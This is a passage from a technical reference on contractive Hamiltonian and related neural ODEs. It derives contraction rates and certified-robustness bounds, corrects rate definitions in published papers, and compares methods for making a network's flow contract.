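$$\beta = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{c_2 + c_1}.$$

The midpoint $\beta$ gives the typical curvature. The ratio $\alpha$ gives the relative spread around it, from 0 if the curvature is the same everywhere to nearly 1 if some directions are almost flat. For the valley above with curvatures 1 and 9, $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

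### How much damping contraction requires

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper takes a constant skew-symmetric $J$ and a number $\epsilon > 0$ with $\alpha^2 + \epsilon < 1$. It concludes that the CH-NODE is contractive if

$$\gamma \ge \sqrt{\frac{(\alpha^2 + \epsilon)\,\lambda_J}{1 - \alpha^2 - \epsilon}}.$$

Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, $\gamma$ only has to exceed the value of the right-hand side at $\epsilon = 0$. In terms of the curvature bounds, that value is

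$$\gamma_{\min} = \sqrt{\lambda_J}\;\frac{c_2 - c_1}{2\sqrt{c_1 c_2}}.$$

The required damping is proportional to the strength of $J$. If the highest curvature is much larger than the lowest, the required damping is also roughly proportional to the square root of their ratio. For the valley with curvatures 1 and 9 and $\lambda_J = 1$, it is $8/6 \approx 1.33$, far above the damping of 0.1 at which the gap more than doubled.

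The proof builds on a control theory paper, *On contraction of time-varying port-Hamiltonian systems* (Barabanov, Ortega and Pyrkin, 2019), which gave conditions for contraction as linear matrix inequalities that a computer can check efficiently. With $R = \gamma I$, Zakwan and colleagues can solve their inequality by hand and obtain a formula for $\gamma$, so training does not need a matrix inequality solver.

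Related theorems need similar information. *Robust trajectory tracking for underactuated mechanical systems without velocity measurements* (2023), which uses contraction to make machines follow a planned path, also assumes upper and lower bounds on the Hessian. *Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (2025) notes that an earlier condition limits $J$ relative to the damping matrix, just as the formula for $\gamma_{\min}$ does. It found only two groups of earlier papers on the contraction of such systems.

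### The contraction rate

A certified radius requires a contraction rate as well as proof that the system contracts, and the logarithmic norm gives this rate directly. The derivation below is this reference's own and does not appear in the 2022 paper.

Let $F = J - \gamma I$. The Jacobian of the vector field is $FM$, and its logarithmic norm is the largest value of $v^\top F M v$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1. Write the Hessian as $M = \beta I + X$, where $X$ holds the deviations from the typical curvature. The eigenvalues of $X$ lie between $-\alpha\beta$ and $\alpha\beta$. Because $J$ is skew-symmetric, $v^\top J v = 0$, and hence

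$$v^\top F M v = -\beta\gamma + (F^\top v)^\top (X v) \le -\beta\gamma + \|F^\top v\|\,\|Xv\|.$$

The length of $Xv$ is at most $\alpha\beta$. Expanding the square of the other length gives $\|F^\top v\|^2 = \gamma^2 + \|J^\top v\|^2 \le \gamma^2 + \lambda_J$. The logarithmic norm is therefore at most $-c$, with

$$c = \beta\left(\gamma - \alpha\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J}\right).$$

This $c$ is positive exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds $\gamma_{\min}$, so the derivation also confirms the condition in Theorem 1. The rate holds in the Euclidean norm with no overshoot constant, so it can be used directly in the flow bound $e^{-cT}$.

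A slightly weaker bound makes the parts easier to see:

$$c \ge \gamma c_1 - \frac{(c_2 - c_1)\,\lambda_J}{4\gamma}.$$

The first term is the contraction rate that the damping produces in the flattest direction. The second is how much $J$ can reduce that rate by turning gaps between trajectories from steep directions into shallow ones. $J$ can never raise the guaranteed rate above $\gamma c_1$, even if it helps learning.

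The formula for $c$ gives the best rate that can be guaranteed from $c_1$, $c_2$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda_J$ alone, because the inequalities in the derivation become equalities for the worst direction in the two-dimensional valley. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula gives $c = 5(2 - 0.8\sqrt5) \approx 1.06$ there, and the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part is $-c$.

### Why ε is not a rate, and how ρ compares

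The 2022 paper calls $\epsilon$ the contraction rate of the CH-NODE. It is not a rate per unit of time, and putting it into $e^{-cT}$ can produce an invalid radius. Rearranging the condition on $\gamma$ shows what $\epsilon$ measures:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J} - \alpha^2.$$

Doubling both $J$ and $\gamma$ makes the state move twice as fast along the same paths and doubles the contraction rate. The right-hand side does not change.

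When $J = 0$, the guaranteed rate is $\gamma c_1$, since $\beta(1 - \alpha) = c_1$, but the condition on $\epsilon$ reduces to $\epsilon < 1 - \alpha^2$, which does not depend on $\gamma$. For example, with $K = 0$, $Q = 0$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the equation is $dz/dt = -0.01z$, and every gap still has 99% of its length at $T = 1$. Since $\alpha = 0$, the theorem allows $\epsilon = 0.99$. If $\epsilon$ were the rate, gaps would shrink to 37% of their length, so a radius based on it would be 2.7 times too large.

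*On Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, a poster by Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate about the same work, states Theorem 1 without calling $\epsilon$ a rate.

Theorem 2, the paper's bound on the sensitivity of the final state, does give a valid rate, $\rho/2$, where

$$\rho = \frac{\epsilon\,\beta\,(\gamma^2 + \lambda_J)}{\gamma}.$$

The appendix's $\rho$ is half the theorem's, so using the theorem's $\rho$ in the appendix's bound $e^{-\rho t}$ mistakenly doubles the rate.

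To compare $\rho/2$ with $c$, let $s = \alpha\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \lambda_J}$ and give $\epsilon$ the largest value that the condition allows. Then

$$\frac{\rho}{2} = \beta(\gamma - s)\cdot\frac{\gamma + s}{2\gamma}, \qquad c = \beta(\gamma - s).$$

Contraction requires $s < \gamma$, so the extra fraction lies between one half and 1. Theorem 2 therefore gives a rate between half the directly derived rate and the full rate. A smaller $\epsilon$ lowers $\rho/2$ further without changing the network.

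| Example | Largest $\epsilon$ | $\rho/2$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $dz/dt = -0.01z$ | just under 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Curvatures 1 and 9, $\lambda_J = 1$, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Curvatures 0.0004 and 1.0004, $\lambda_J = 1$, $\gamma = 50$ | 0.0012 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

In the first row $\epsilon$ is about a hundred times the true rate, and in the last it is about a twelfth of $c$.

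### An example with κ = 0.0004

The last row of the table uses settings from the paper's experiments on handwritten digits. Zakwan and colleagues set $\kappa = 0.0004$ and $Q = 0$, the latter to keep the number of trainable parameters close to that of the networks they compared. They used tanh, so $S = 1$. Suppose in addition that $\|K\| = 1$ and $\lambda_J = 1$. The curvature bounds are then

$$c_1 = 0.0004, \qquad c_2 = 1.0004,$$

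which give $\beta = 0.5004$ and $\alpha = 0.9992$. The highest curvature is about 2,500 times the lowest, and contraction requires $\gamma > 25.0$.

With twice that damping, $\gamma = 50$, the rate is

$$c = 0.5004\left(50 - 0.9992\sqrt{2501}\right) \approx 0.015.$$

The deepest digit classifier in the paper has 12 layers with a step of 0.1, so $T = 1.2$. Over that time the flow's bound is $e^{-0.018} \approx 0.98$, so the certified radius would be only 2% larger than that of a flow that merely never expands distances.

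A better proof would hardly lower the 98% bound. Far from the centre of the landscape, every tanh unit is saturated and its slope is almost zero, so only the $\kappa$ term still draws trajectories together. Gaps between trajectories there shrink at a rate of about $\gamma\kappa = 0.02$, which leaves them at 97.6% of their original size by $T = 1.2$. No bound that covers all possible states can fall below that figure.

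Halving every gap by $T = 1.2$ through damping alone would require a $\gamma$ of about 1,450, which would make the equation so fast that a solver would need many very short steps. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.5 instead changes the curvature bounds to 0.5 and 1.5 and lowers the threshold to 0.58, so that $\gamma = 1.5$ gives a rate of 0.60 and a flow bound of 0.49. However, it also strengthens the pull towards the centre in every direction, including those that separate the classes.

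A local certificate could also give a much tighter bound if the images keep the units away from saturation. Suppose every tanh slope stays above 0.1 within some distance of a clean trajectory, and the smallest singular value of $K$ is 0.5. The lowest curvature there is at least $0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.0004 = 0.0254$, more than sixty times the global value. With $\gamma = 50$, the rate rises to at least 1.26 and the flow's bound drops to 0.22. The resulting radius would be valid only up to the edge of the region where the slopes were checked.

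None of these numbers is the rate of the classifier that Zakwan and colleagues trained. They report neither the $\gamma$ used on the digits nor the norms of the trained $K$, and refer readers to their public code for further details. Without both values, one cannot tell how strongly those networks contracted.

### Keeping the network contractive during training

The curvature bounds depend on the weights, so a $\gamma$ that suffices at the start of training can become too small later. In the example with $\gamma = 50$, doubling $\|K\|$ from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 25 to 50 and reduces the guaranteed rate to practically zero. Zakwan and colleagues therefore recompute $\gamma$ after every weight update:

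1. Run the training images through the network with the current $\gamma$ and compute the loss.
2. Update the weights by backpropagation, the standard method for computing how the loss depends on each weight.
3. Compute $c_1$ and $c_2$ from the new weights, then update $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ so that the condition in Theorem 1 holds again.

Training can stop after any complete round, because the last step restores the condition that makes the network contractive. If training stops between steps 2 and 3, the network may not be contractive.

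There is no proof that the loop converges. Step 2 reduces the loss while treating $\gamma$ as a constant, but step 3 then changes $\gamma$, and with it the network. For example, if step 2 lowers the loss by increasing $K$, step 3 raises $\gamma$, which changes how the flow contracts and may raise the loss before the next update. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the procedure always converged in their experiments.

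Satisfying the condition only just gives a rate close to zero. Someone who wants a particular rate $c$ can solve the direct formula for $\gamma$. With $u = c/\beta$, the solution is

$$\gamma = \frac{u + \alpha\sqrt{u^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\lambda_J}}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

For curvatures 1 and 9 and a target rate of 1.06, this returns $\gamma \approx 2$. Using the formula in step 3 keeps the rate constant while the weights change. One could also replace $\gamma$ with the formula in the equation itself, so that backpropagation accounts for how each weight affects $\gamma$. Every setting of the weights would then contract at the target rate, and the loop would reduce to ordinary training. This suggestion follows from the formula, but the 2022 paper does not test it.

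Computing the rate layer by layer also improves it. Theorem 1 combines the lowest curvature of any layer with the highest of any other, so a single layer can lower the rate for the whole network. Suppose eleven of the twelve layers have $\|K\| = 1$ and one has $\|K\| = 2$, with $\gamma = 50$ throughout. The global bounds give a rate of almost zero for the whole network. Separate bounds give 0.015 for eleven layers and almost zero for one, and adding up the rates over time preserves eleven twelfths of the exponent that the network would have if all twelve layers had $\|K\| = 1$.

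### Gradients that cannot explode

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the derivative of the final state with respect to each earlier state. In a deep network these derivatives can become so large that training breaks down, a problem known as exploding gradients. Theorem 2 rules this out within the flow. With time $t$ remaining, the derivative has norm at most $e^{-\rho t/2}$, which never exceeds 1. The contraction that keeps perturbations from growing therefore also keeps the gradient from growing during backpropagation. The direct derivation gives the same result with the bound $e^{-ct}$.

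Other methods obtain such bounds by forcing the weight matrices to be orthogonal or unitary, which makes training require more computation. The CH-NODE leaves the weight matrices unconstrained and adjusts only $\gamma$. In a test with 16 layers, Zakwan and colleagues found that the norms of these derivatives stayed within the bound of 1 during training.

Gradients can still vanish in the damped model. Galimberti and colleagues proved that, with a suitable discretisation, the gradients of the undamped H-DNN cannot vanish at any depth, but preventing them from exploding requires regularisation. Adding damping reverses the two risks. In the example with $\gamma = 50$, gaps between trajectories near the centre of the landscape, where the tanh slopes are close to 1, can shrink at a rate of about 50. By $T = 1.2$ such a gap has shrunk by a factor of $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$, and so has the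 corresponding gradient. Gaps in the saturated region shrink by only 2% over the same time. The certificate has to use the slowest rate, even though the fastest rate determines how much of the training signal reaches the early layers.

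## Other ways to make the flow contract

The CH-NODE needs damping because its matrix $J$ multiplies the gradient of the energy and can turn the gap between two trajectories toward a direction in which it grows. Other designs avoid this problem, or start from a more common vector field such as $\sigma(Wz + b)$ and restrict its weights. Some contract for all parameter values. Others only encourage contraction during training or modify a network afterwards, and their contraction rate can be used in a certificate only after the final weights are checked.

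### Gradient flows of convex potentials

The simplest alternative moves the state straight downhill on a convex function $V$, called the potential:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\nabla V(z).$$

If $V$ is convex, the product $(\nabla V(\tilde z) - \nabla V(z))^\top(\tilde z - z)$ is never negative. The squared gap $\|\tilde z - z\|^2$ changes at a rate of $-2$ times this product, so it cannot grow and the flow is non-expansive. If $V$ is strongly convex, meaning the product is always at least $\mu\|\tilde z - z\|^2$ for some $\mu > 0$, the flow contracts at rate $\mu$.

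A trainable version uses a weight matrix $P$, a bias $p$ and a non-decreasing activation function:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -P^\top\sigma(Pz + p).$$

This is the CH-NODE with $J = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and no quadratic terms. If the slopes of $\sigma$ are at least $a$, the rate is at least $a\,\lambda_{\min}(P^\top P)$. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* derives this for the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. An ordinary ReLU has $a = 0$, so the bound only guarantees that the flow does not expand. Adding $\tfrac{m}{2}\|z\|^2$ to the potential adds $-mz$ to the vector field and $m$ to the rate, for any weights. With $m = 0.5$ and $T = 2$, the flow's Lipschitz bound is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

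A pure gradient flow cannot circulate, because its Jacobian is symmetric. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add a linear term $A_t z$, where $A_t$ is skew-symmetric and can change with time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\nabla V_t(z) + A_t z.$$

The added term does not affect the logarithmic norm, so training can make the rotation arbitrarily strong. For a potential with curvatures 1 and 9, this flow contracts at rate 1 for every $A_t$, whereas a CH-NODE with a unit-strength $J$ needs a damping coefficient above 1.33 to contract at all. However, Meunier and colleagues show that a function whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere is linear, so the rotation must be linear and all the nonlinearity has to come from the potential.

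The quadratic term provides a contraction rate at almost no computational cost, but the rate alone does not enlarge the certified radii. Define the rescaled state $u(t) = e^{mt}z(t)$. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, substituting $u$ into the equation with the $-mz$ term gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -P^\top\sigma\big(Pu + e^{mt}p\big).$$

This is the same flow without the quadratic term, except that its biases grow with time. The contracting flow's final state is $u(T)$ multiplied by $e^{-mT}$, so a linear readout with weights $e^{mT}$ times larger recovers the same scores. In the radius, the larger weights exactly cancel the smaller flow bound. The size of $m$ therefore does not by itself measure robustness, though the quadratic term can still help training find a better classifier.

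Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, point out that a contracting vector field that does not change with time has a single equilibrium, which attracts every trajectory. The flow map over one unit of time shrinks all distances, so it has exactly one fixed point by Banach's fixed-point theorem. That point must be an equilibrium, because if it moved during the unit of time, every other point on its path would also be a fixed point. Trajectories from all classes therefore approach the same point, and the classifier has to read out the state before they merge.

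A flow can gain flexibility by alternating contracting and expanding phases. Suppose the weights are orthogonal and the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between $a$ and 1. Then an expanding phase of length $\bar t$ multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most $e^{\bar t}$, and a contracting phase of length $t$ multiplies it by at most $e^{-at}$. The combination is non-expansive if $\bar t \le at$. With $a = 0.5$, this guarantee requires the contracting phase to last at least twice as long as the expanding phase.

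*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* compares these options on a toy problem, classifying points in a plane, with 100 runs of a ten-layer network for each. Networks that used only contracting fields reached a median accuracy of 97.3% with a median total integration time of 19.8. Networks that alternated these with fields that may expand reached a similar median accuracy, 98%, in less than a tenth of the time, 1.84. The problem is too small to show how large the difference would be for images.

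$P$ can be a convolution, in which case $P^\top$ is the corresponding transposed convolution. In that paper's image experiments, Celledoni and co-authors used a penalty to make the filters approximately orthogonal. The rate equals $a$ only if the filters are exactly orthogonal, so a certificate would need the smallest singular value of the trained convolution. The quadratic term avoids this calculation because its contribution $m$ does not depend on $P$.

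### Diagonal dominance

Many neural ODEs use the vector field $\sigma(Wz + b)$, which in general is not the gradient of a potential. In 2025 Zakwan and colleagues derived a condition on $W$ that makes this field contract, provided the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between two positive numbers, $a$ and $S$.

The Jacobian is $DW$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the current slopes $d_i$. Let $N = DW + W^\top D$, which is twice the symmetric part of the Jacobian. Its entries are

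$$N_{ii} = 2d_i W_{ii}, \qquad N_{ij} = d_i W_{ij} + d_j W_{ji}.$$

Gershgorin's theorem bounds the eigenvalues of $N$. Take an eigenvalue $\lambda$ with eigenvector $v$, and let $v_i$ be the entry of $v$ with the largest absolute value. Row $i$ of $Nv = \lambda v$ gives

$$(\lambda - N_{ii})\,v_i = \sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}\,v_j.$$

After division by $v_i$, none of the ratios $v_j/v_i$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $\lambda \le N_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}|N_{ij}|$. If $W_{ii}$ is negative, $N_{ii}$ is at most $2aW_{ii}$, and each off-diagonal term is at most $S(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|)$. All eigenvalues of $N$ therefore lie below $-\rho$ if

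$$2a\,W_{ii} + S\sum_{j \ne i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big) < -\rho \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The condition holds at every state, because it allows for every combination of slopes. It also requires large negative diagonal entries. Suppose the slopes range from 0.1 to 1, $\rho = 2$, and the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in row $i$ and column $i$ sum to 3. The condition becomes $0.2\,W_{ii} + 3 < -2$, so $W_{ii}$ must be below $-25$.

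Part of this cost comes from a loose step in the proof. The slope $d_i$ multiplies the whole of row $i$, but the condition uses its lowest value for the diagonal entry and its highest value for the rest of the row. Using one value throughout gives the weaker requirement

$$a\,(2W_{ii} + R_i) + S\,C_i < -\rho,$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the absolute off-diagonal sums of row $i$ and column $i$, and $2W_{ii} + R_i$ must be negative. If $R_i = C_i = 1.5$ in the example, the threshold rises from $-25$ to $-18.25$.

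Gershgorin's theorem also ignores cancellation between entries, which matters more as the matrix grows. For a random matrix with 784 rows and normally distributed entries of standard deviation $1/28$, the off-diagonal entries add about 1.4 to the logarithmic norm when all slopes are 1, but the condition bounds their contribution by about 22.

The activation's lowest slope has to be positive. Suppose $\sigma$ is ReLU and only unit $i$ is active at some state. The Jacobian then has a single nonzero row $w$, and its logarithmic norm is $\tfrac12(W_{ii} + \|w\|)$. This is positive whenever unit $i$ receives input from any other unit, however negative $W_{ii}$ is. Tanh has the same problem because its slope gets arbitrarily close to zero. Zakwan and colleagues therefore used $\sigma(x) = 0.1x + 0.9\log(1 + e^x)$, a smooth leaky ReLU with slopes between 0.1 and 1. The convex-potential flow can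 use an ordinary ReLU because the matrix $P^\top$ outside the activation keeps the flow's Jacobian symmetric.

The condition is much easier to satisfy in the maximum norm. The logarithmic norm of $DW$ is then the largest value of $d_i(W_{ii} + R_i)$, so each row involves only its own slope $d_i$. A contraction rate of 1 with $a = 0.1$ and $R_i = 1.5$ requires $W_{ii} \le -11.5$, and a ReLU flow is non-expansive if $W_{ii} \le -R_i$. The certificate covers perturbations measured in the maximum norm.

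### Why the rate is half of ρ

For a contraction rate of $\rho$, Zakwan and colleagues require the eigenvalues of $J + J^\top$ to lie below $-\rho$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian. This guarantees only half the rate in their definition, because it limits the square of the gap $\delta$ between two trajectories:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top(\bar J + \bar J^\top)\,\delta \le -\rho\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

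where $\bar J$ is the average Jacobian between the two trajectories. Integrating gives $\|\delta(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\rho t}\|\delta(0)\|^2$, and taking the square root gives

$$\|\delta(t)\| \le e^{-\rho t/2}\,\|\delta(0)\|.$$

The equation $dz/dt = -z$ has $J + J^\top = -2$, so it satisfies the printed condition with $\rho = 1.9$. But gaps between its solutions shrink as $e^{-t}$, not as $e^{-1.9t}$. A rate of $c$ therefore requires the factor of two, $\rho = 2c$, in the condition.

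Using $e^{-\rho T}$ in a certificate would make every radius too large by a factor of $e^{\rho T/2}$. The main experiments in the 2025 paper use $\rho = 2$ and $T = 0.1$, so the error would be about 11%. At $\rho = 15$, the largest value in its experiments, the radius would be 2.1 times too large. The paper computes no certified radii, so this factor does not affect its accuracy measurements.

With the correct factor, the flow's bound under the main settings is $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ if the trained weights satisfy the condition. A certificate would therefore guarantee only that gaps shrink by about 10%.

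### Convolution filters and the diagonal shift

A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few filter entries appear many times, so the condition reduces to one inequality per channel. A state with 8 channels of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 coordinates but needs only 8 inequalities.

Consider 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, with a border of zeros so that the image keeps its size. Every diagonal entry of $W$ for channel $d$ equals $m_d$, the central entry of the filter from channel $d$ to itself. The absolute entries in a row of $W$ sum to at most $F_d^{\text{in}}$, the absolute sum of all filters that feed channel $d$. For a column, the limit is $F_d^{\text{out}}$, the absolute sum of all filters that channel $d$ feeds. Since both sums include the central entry, the condition becomes

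$$2a\,m_d + S\big(F_d^{\text{in}} + F_d^{\text{out}} - 2|m_d|\big) < -\rho \quad \text{for every channel } d.$$

With 8 channels, each $F_d$ has 71 entries besides the central one. If all of them have absolute value 0.05, they contribute $142 \times 0.05 = 7.1$. With activation slopes from 0.1 to 1 and $\rho = 2$, the central entry must be below $-45.5$, about 900 times the size of any other entry. Each pixel's velocity then depends mostly on its own value, which undermines the purpose of a convolution. Raising the lowest slope to 0.5 relaxes the threshold to $-9.1$ but makes the activation function closer to linear.

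Zakwan and colleagues also describe a way to enforce the condition by construction. Training leaves the off-diagonal entries of $W$ free, and a formula sets the diagonal:

$$W_{ii} = -\frac{1}{2a}\Big(\rho + \tau + S\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big)\Big), \qquad \tau > 0.$$

They write this as a correction added to the trained diagonal, but the original diagonal entry cancels out. The network contracts at a rate of at least $\rho/2$ after every weight update, so training needs neither a penalty nor a projection. Making $\tau$ a separate trainable positive number for each row would let training reach every matrix that satisfies the condition.

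For convolutions, the same formula can set the central entry $m_d$. The large diagonal makes the equation stiff, meaning that some parts of the state change much faster than others. In the example with $W_{ii} = -25$, gaps can shrink at a rate of more than 20 where all slopes are 1, but the certificate can use only a rate of 1. The fast parts force the solver to take short steps without improving the certificate. The 2025 experiments use the penalty described next instead.

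### Penalties during training

One method adds to the training loss a penalty that grows when the network violates a contraction condition. This leaves the architecture unchanged and lets training trade contraction against accuracy, so the penalty alone does not guarantee that the flow contracts.

The most general penalty in the 2025 paper evaluates the Jacobian at each state that the training images visit. With $[x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$, it adds

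$$\big[\rho + \lambda_{\max}(J + J^\top)\big]_+$$

for each image and solver step. The term is zero where the condition holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. It works for any smooth vector field, but it is expensive. The Jacobian for the state with 6,272 coordinates has 39 million entries, and the penalty needs an eigenvalue of such a matrix for every image and step.

Even if the penalty is zero, the contraction condition is known to hold only at the sampled states, so a certificate still requires a bound on the logarithmic norm everywhere, or throughout a tube around the clean trajectory.

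The weight penalty is cheaper and easier to certify. It applies $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ to

$$\rho + 2(a + S)\,W_{ii} + S\sum_{j}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big),$$

where the sum now includes $j = i$. If $W_{ii}$ is negative, the extra terms cancel and leave the diagonal-dominance condition. If $W_{ii}$ is positive, they add to the penalty and push the entry down. The version for convolutions replaces the matrix entries with filter entries, as above. A weight penalty of zero implies the condition at every state, up to the difference between "less than" and "at most".

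Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the classification loss, so it may stop with the penalty still above zero. A user therefore has to evaluate the inequalities on the final weights. If some of them fail for the intended $\rho$, the same calculation still gives a usable bound:

$$\|\delta(t)\| \le e^{\nu t/2}\,\|\delta(0)\|, \qquad \nu = \max_i\Big[2a\,W_{ii} + S\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big)\Big].$$

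This formula also requires every $W_{ii}$ to be negative. In the example with an off-diagonal sum of 3, if training stops at $W_{ii} = -20$ in every row instead of going below $-25$, then $\nu = -1$ and the certified rate is 0.5 instead of 1. At $W_{ii} = -10$, $\nu = 1$, and the certificate guarantees only that gaps grow no faster than $e^{t/2}$.

Zakwan and colleagues do not report whether their trained filters satisfy the inequalities. The penalised networks withstood noise and attacks better than unpenalised ones, but this does not show that they contract at the intended rate.

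### Bounding the logarithmic norm of a trained network

Diagonal dominance can reject a network that does contract, because it replaces the logarithmic norm with a sum of absolute values. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* approaches the logarithmic norm directly. For the field $\sigma(Az + b)$ with slopes between $a$ and 1, it seeks

$$\delta_\star = \max_D\,\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{DA + A^\top D}{2}\right),$$

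where the diagonal entries of $D$ range over $[a, 1]$. This value gives the flow bound $e^{\delta_\star T}$.

Computing the eigenvalue for a given $D$ is routine, but there are too many choices of $D$ to check them all. The eigenvalue is the maximum of $x^\top D A x$ over all unit vectors $x$. For a fixed $x$ this expression is linear in $D$, so the maximum over $x$ is a convex function of $D$. A convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so it is enough to check slopes that equal $a$ or 1. With 50 units, there are still $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, such combinations.

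In that paper, Guglielmi, De Marinis and co-authors use a gradient method instead. If $x$ is the unit eigenvector for the current largest eigenvalue and $y = Ax$, the derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to the slope $d_i$ is $x_i y_i$. The method raises each slope with a positive derivative, lowers each slope with a negative one, and stops changing a slope when it reaches $a$ or 1. It repeats the eigenvalue calculation as the slopes change, until no permitted change increases the eigenvalue.

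The result may be only a local maximum, in which case the method underestimates $\delta_\star$. This may be harmless when the goal is to make a network more stable in practice, but a certified radius based on the estimate could be too large. A safe bound follows from writing $D$ as its midpoint $\tfrac{1+a}{2}I$ plus a deviation of norm at most $\tfrac{1-a}{2}$:

$$\delta_\star \le \frac{1+a}{2}\,\mu_2(A) + \frac{1-a}{2}\,\|A\|,$$

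where $\mu_2(A)$ is the logarithmic norm of $A$ and $\|A\|$ its largest singular value. If $\mu_2(A) = -3$, $\|A\| = 4$ and $a = 0.5$, the bound is $-1.25$, so the flow contracts at a rate of at least 1.25. With $a = 0.1$ the bound is $+0.15$, which does not prove contraction, although the flow may still contract. The gradient method gives a value below the true maximum and this formula gives one above it, so together they show how much a certificate could gain from a better proof.

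One can also keep the weights and change the activation function. The same paper looks for the smallest lower slope at which a given $A$ remains non-expansive. In the example, the safe bound falls to zero at $a = 1/7$, so $A$ remains non-expansive for any activation function with slopes between $1/7$ and 1.

### Changing the weights as little as possible

If $\delta_\star$ is too large, one can modify the weights. The simplest method subtracts $s$ times the identity from $A$, which lowers every diagonal entry by $s$. This is certain to work if $s$ is large enough, but with slopes as low as 0.1, the guaranteed reduction in $\delta_\star$ is only $0.1s$. It also alters the network's behavior in directions where it was already contracting.

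*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* instead looks for the matrix $\Delta$ with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, such that

$$\max_D\,\mu_2\big(D(A + \Delta)\big) = \delta$$

for a chosen target $\delta$.

A selective change can be much smaller than a uniform one, as the case in which all slopes equal 1 shows. Suppose the symmetric part of a 100-by-100 matrix has one eigenvalue of 4.65, all the others are below 1, and the target logarithmic norm is 1. Lowering only the large eigenvalue requires a change of Frobenius norm 3.65. Subtracting 3.65 from every diagonal entry achieves the same logarithmic norm with a change of Frobenius norm 36.5.

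With variable slopes, the worst $D$ can change as the weights change, so the problem requires an iterative method with two levels:

1. The inner level fixes the size $\varepsilon$ of the change and searches for the best direction. For the current worst slopes, it reduces the sum of the squared amounts by which eigenvalues exceed $\delta$.
2. The outer level adjusts $\varepsilon$ with a method similar to Newton's until the worst-case logarithmic norm reaches the target.

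The problem is not convex and may have several minimisers, so the algorithm may not find the smallest change. For a certificate, finding the smallest change is less important than bounding the logarithmic norm of the modified matrix from above. The algorithm also works within a prescribed linear subspace of matrices, such as the convolution matrices, so in principle the modified layer can remain a convolution.

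The network with $\delta_\star \approx 4.65$, whose flow bound is about 105, shows why such a correction is needed. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* reports that the network was trained on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, and that a one-step attack that changed pixels by up to 0.06 reduced its accuracy from 97.7% to 49.5%. A target of $\delta = 1$ would lower the flow bound to 2.7, and $\delta = 0$ would lower it to 1.

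Changing the weights also changes the predictions on clean images. For $T = 1$ and a readout with norm 1, the same paper proves that no output vector moves by more than

$$C\,\|\Delta\|\,\frac{e^\delta - 1}{\delta},$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest singular value of the change and $C$ is the largest norm that the original network's state reaches. If $C = 10$, $\|\Delta\| = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$, the scores move by at most 0.86. With $\|\Delta\| = 3.65$, the limit is 63, which is probably far larger than any useful margin. The theorem is therefore informative only for small changes. For larger ones the network needs further training, and the 2025 method runs the correction within the training loop so that the other weights can adapt.

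*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* proves that a network with a limited flow can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the encoder and readout weights are unrestricted. But those weights can undo the flow's contraction, so limiting the flow alone gives no useful bound on the whole classifier. If the norms of the encoder and readout are also fixed, the network can no longer approximate every continuous function. For example, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 cannot closely approximate $f(x) = 10x$.

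### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential, optionally with linear rotation | Non-expansive for all weights; a quadratic term $\tfrac m2\|z\|^2$ adds $m$ to the rate | All nonlinearity must come from the gradient of a potential | Yes, with a transposed convolution outside the activation |
| Diagonal dominance enforced by a shift | Contraction at rate $\rho/2$ everywhere | Large negative diagonal entries, a stiff equation and slopes bounded away from zero | Yes, with one inequality per channel |
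| Penalty on the Jacobian | None without a separate global or local proof | An eigenvalue calculation for every image and solver step | Yes, but expensive for large states |
| Penalty on the weights | None until the trained weights pass the inequalities; then rate $\rho/2$ | Possible loss of accuracy, and the same conservative condition as the shift | Yes, directly on the filters |
| Minimal weight change | Flow bound $e^{\delta T}$ if a safe upper bound confirms the target $\delta$ | A non-convex problem with repeated eigenvalue calculations | Possible in principle if the change is restricted to convolutions |

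## How to keep the guarantee when the equation is solved numerically

The bound $e^{-cT}$ applies to the exact solution of the differential equation, but in practice the classifier uses a solver that moves the state in finite steps. A step that is too long can push two states apart even where the exact flow draws them together. Zakwan and colleagues used forward Euler steps of $h = 0.1$ for their digit classifiers, so the networks they tested are chains of 4, 8 or 12 steps, and a certificate has to cover those steps.

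### How long a forward Euler step can be

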